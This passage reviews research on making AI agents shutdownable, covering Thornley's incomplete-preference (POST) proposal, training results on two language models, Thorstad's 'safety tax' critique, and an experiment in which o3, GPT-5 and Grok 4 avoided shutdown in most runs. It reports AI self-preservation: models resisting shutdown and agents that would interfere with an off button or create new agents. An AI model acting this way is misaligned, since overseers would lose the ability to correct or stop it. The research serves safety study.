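A perfect score would not show that the choices were good. A model that always spends half its budget on bread and half on peanuts satisfies the axiom, even when it is shopping for a child with a peanut allergy. More generally, Andrews writes that consistent beliefs and utilities "could both be terrible". Buchanan and Foster went beyond consistency by specifying the utility function in training, but only for choices between portfolios.

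Mazeika and colleagues tried to change what a model prefers, an approach they call utility control. They simulated a citizens' assembly and trained a model to match its preferences. They report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios. The results concern stated preferences, so they don't show whether the model's advice or actions changed. The method also depends on how well the simulated citizens represent real ones.

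Successful training of either kind would make a system easier to predict. A hospital that had checked an assistant's priorities on a thousand cases could be more confident about the next one. With an inconsistent assistant, a good record might depend on how the questions were worded. But if a system consistently pursues a bad outcome, it has a reason to resist being corrected or switched off, since either would make that outcome less likely.

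### Incomplete preferences about shutdown

Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes keeping an agent's preferences coherent about how it does its work but incomplete about how long it runs. The idea follows from his earlier theorem about agents that care only about results, look ahead, and can influence whether someone presses their off button. Under some further assumptions, such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when it stays on, and to cause the press if it prefers what happens when it is off. An agent with complete preferences avoids both only if it is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and a small improvement to either would end that indifference. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can persist despite small improvements to either outcome.

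Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of events until shutdown. He abbreviates this condition as POST. He proves that an agent that meets this condition and certain others ignores how likely each length is when calculating expected utility. Such an agent never gives up anything to hasten or delay its shutdown.

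Suppose an agent collects coins, and its owner may switch it off on Monday or Friday. The agent can spend one coin to make Friday more likely.

| Action | Coins if shut down on Monday | Coins if shut down on Friday | Chance of Friday | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Interfere | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An agent that maximised expected coins would interfere with the button. Interfering would leave Thornley's agent with one fewer coin whichever day it stops, so it would leave the button alone. It would still work hard, because it prefers more coins to fewer on either day.

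*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train such agents. An agent repeats the same task many times, and the more often it has already chosen a run length, the less reward it gets for collecting a given share of the available coins. Suppose each earlier choice of a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. After three long runs and one short one, another long run would earn only 81 per cent (0.9²) as much as a short run that collected the same share of coins. The agent can't tell one repetition from another, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

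The early experiments used very simple agents in small grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In new grids, the agents chose fairly randomly between lengths. They also collected 11 to 18 per cent more of the coins available at each length than conventionally trained agents, perhaps because the randomness prevented them from memorising the training grids.

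The researchers' post, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives more recent results for two language models. The training questions offered only guaranteed outcomes. In a harder test, the models could accept a lower score at every possible run length in return for a better chance of running longer.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
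|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that the training generalised, because neither model had practised with gambles. Qwen's average fell well below 50 per cent and Llama's moved further away from it, so the training didn't just make their answers more random.

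But the theory requires that the agent *never* sacrifices anything to influence its shutdown. The trained models almost meet this condition if the software always picks the most likely answer. If it instead samples answers according to their probabilities, a model with a 23 per cent chance of interfering at each opportunity would interfere at least once in ten independent opportunities about 93 per cent of the time.

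Llama may also have learned a cruder rule against influencing shutdown at all. In a control test, influencing shutdown would have raised its score at every length, so an agent of the kind Thornley wants should have done it. Training made Llama reluctant even then, while Qwen behaved more like Thornley's agent. All these tests used single hypothetical choices, so they can't show whether an agent would pick one of several acceptable plans and then defend it, as Wentworth worries it might.

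Other work also recommends incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who sends a robot a shutdown instruction along with information about what they want. One of its requirements is that preferences about shutdown and about other actions do not depend on each other.

### What the gap would cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents like Thornley's have a high "safety tax", meaning they give up a lot of performance for safety. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run or 1,000 in a long one. If it chooses between them at random, it collects 501 coins on average instead of 1,000. Cullen and colleagues would still give it a perfect score for usefulness, because they compare its results only with the best possible results for the length it chose. Adding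 coins to the long run increases this loss without limit.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that his agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, and the researchers plan to test this. The loss of usefulness may be small if the owner decides how long the agent runs. It will be larger in jobs where the agent has to use resources to keep itself running, such as time for repairs.

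Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary, because Thornley's theorem leaves out the possibility that someone asks the agent to shut down. Such a request suggests that continuing would cause harm, so an agent that cared about human preferences would take it seriously. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were told, while solving mathematics problems, that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining *how* to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

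Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour, and that the behaviour is weak evidence about catastrophes. But Thornley designed his proposal as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and such agents may not care about following even clear instructions. The main question is how likely these agents are. Thorstad says that people who expect them need to argue for that assumption, and neither the theorem nor these experiments establish it.

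A reply under the researchers' post concedes a different weakness, which is that an agent trained this way might still create other agents. Exact copies would share its lack of preference about shutdown, but newly trained agents might not.

The pressures that Grace describes could also remove the gap over time. If agents that keep themselves running earn more, developers have a commercial reason to stop training for randomness. Any training that rewards total output will also favour longer runs. Thornley has acknowledged that agents may have no reason of their own to protect their preferential gaps. Developers would therefore have to maintain the gap deliberately, even when a competitor's agent trained without it gets more done.
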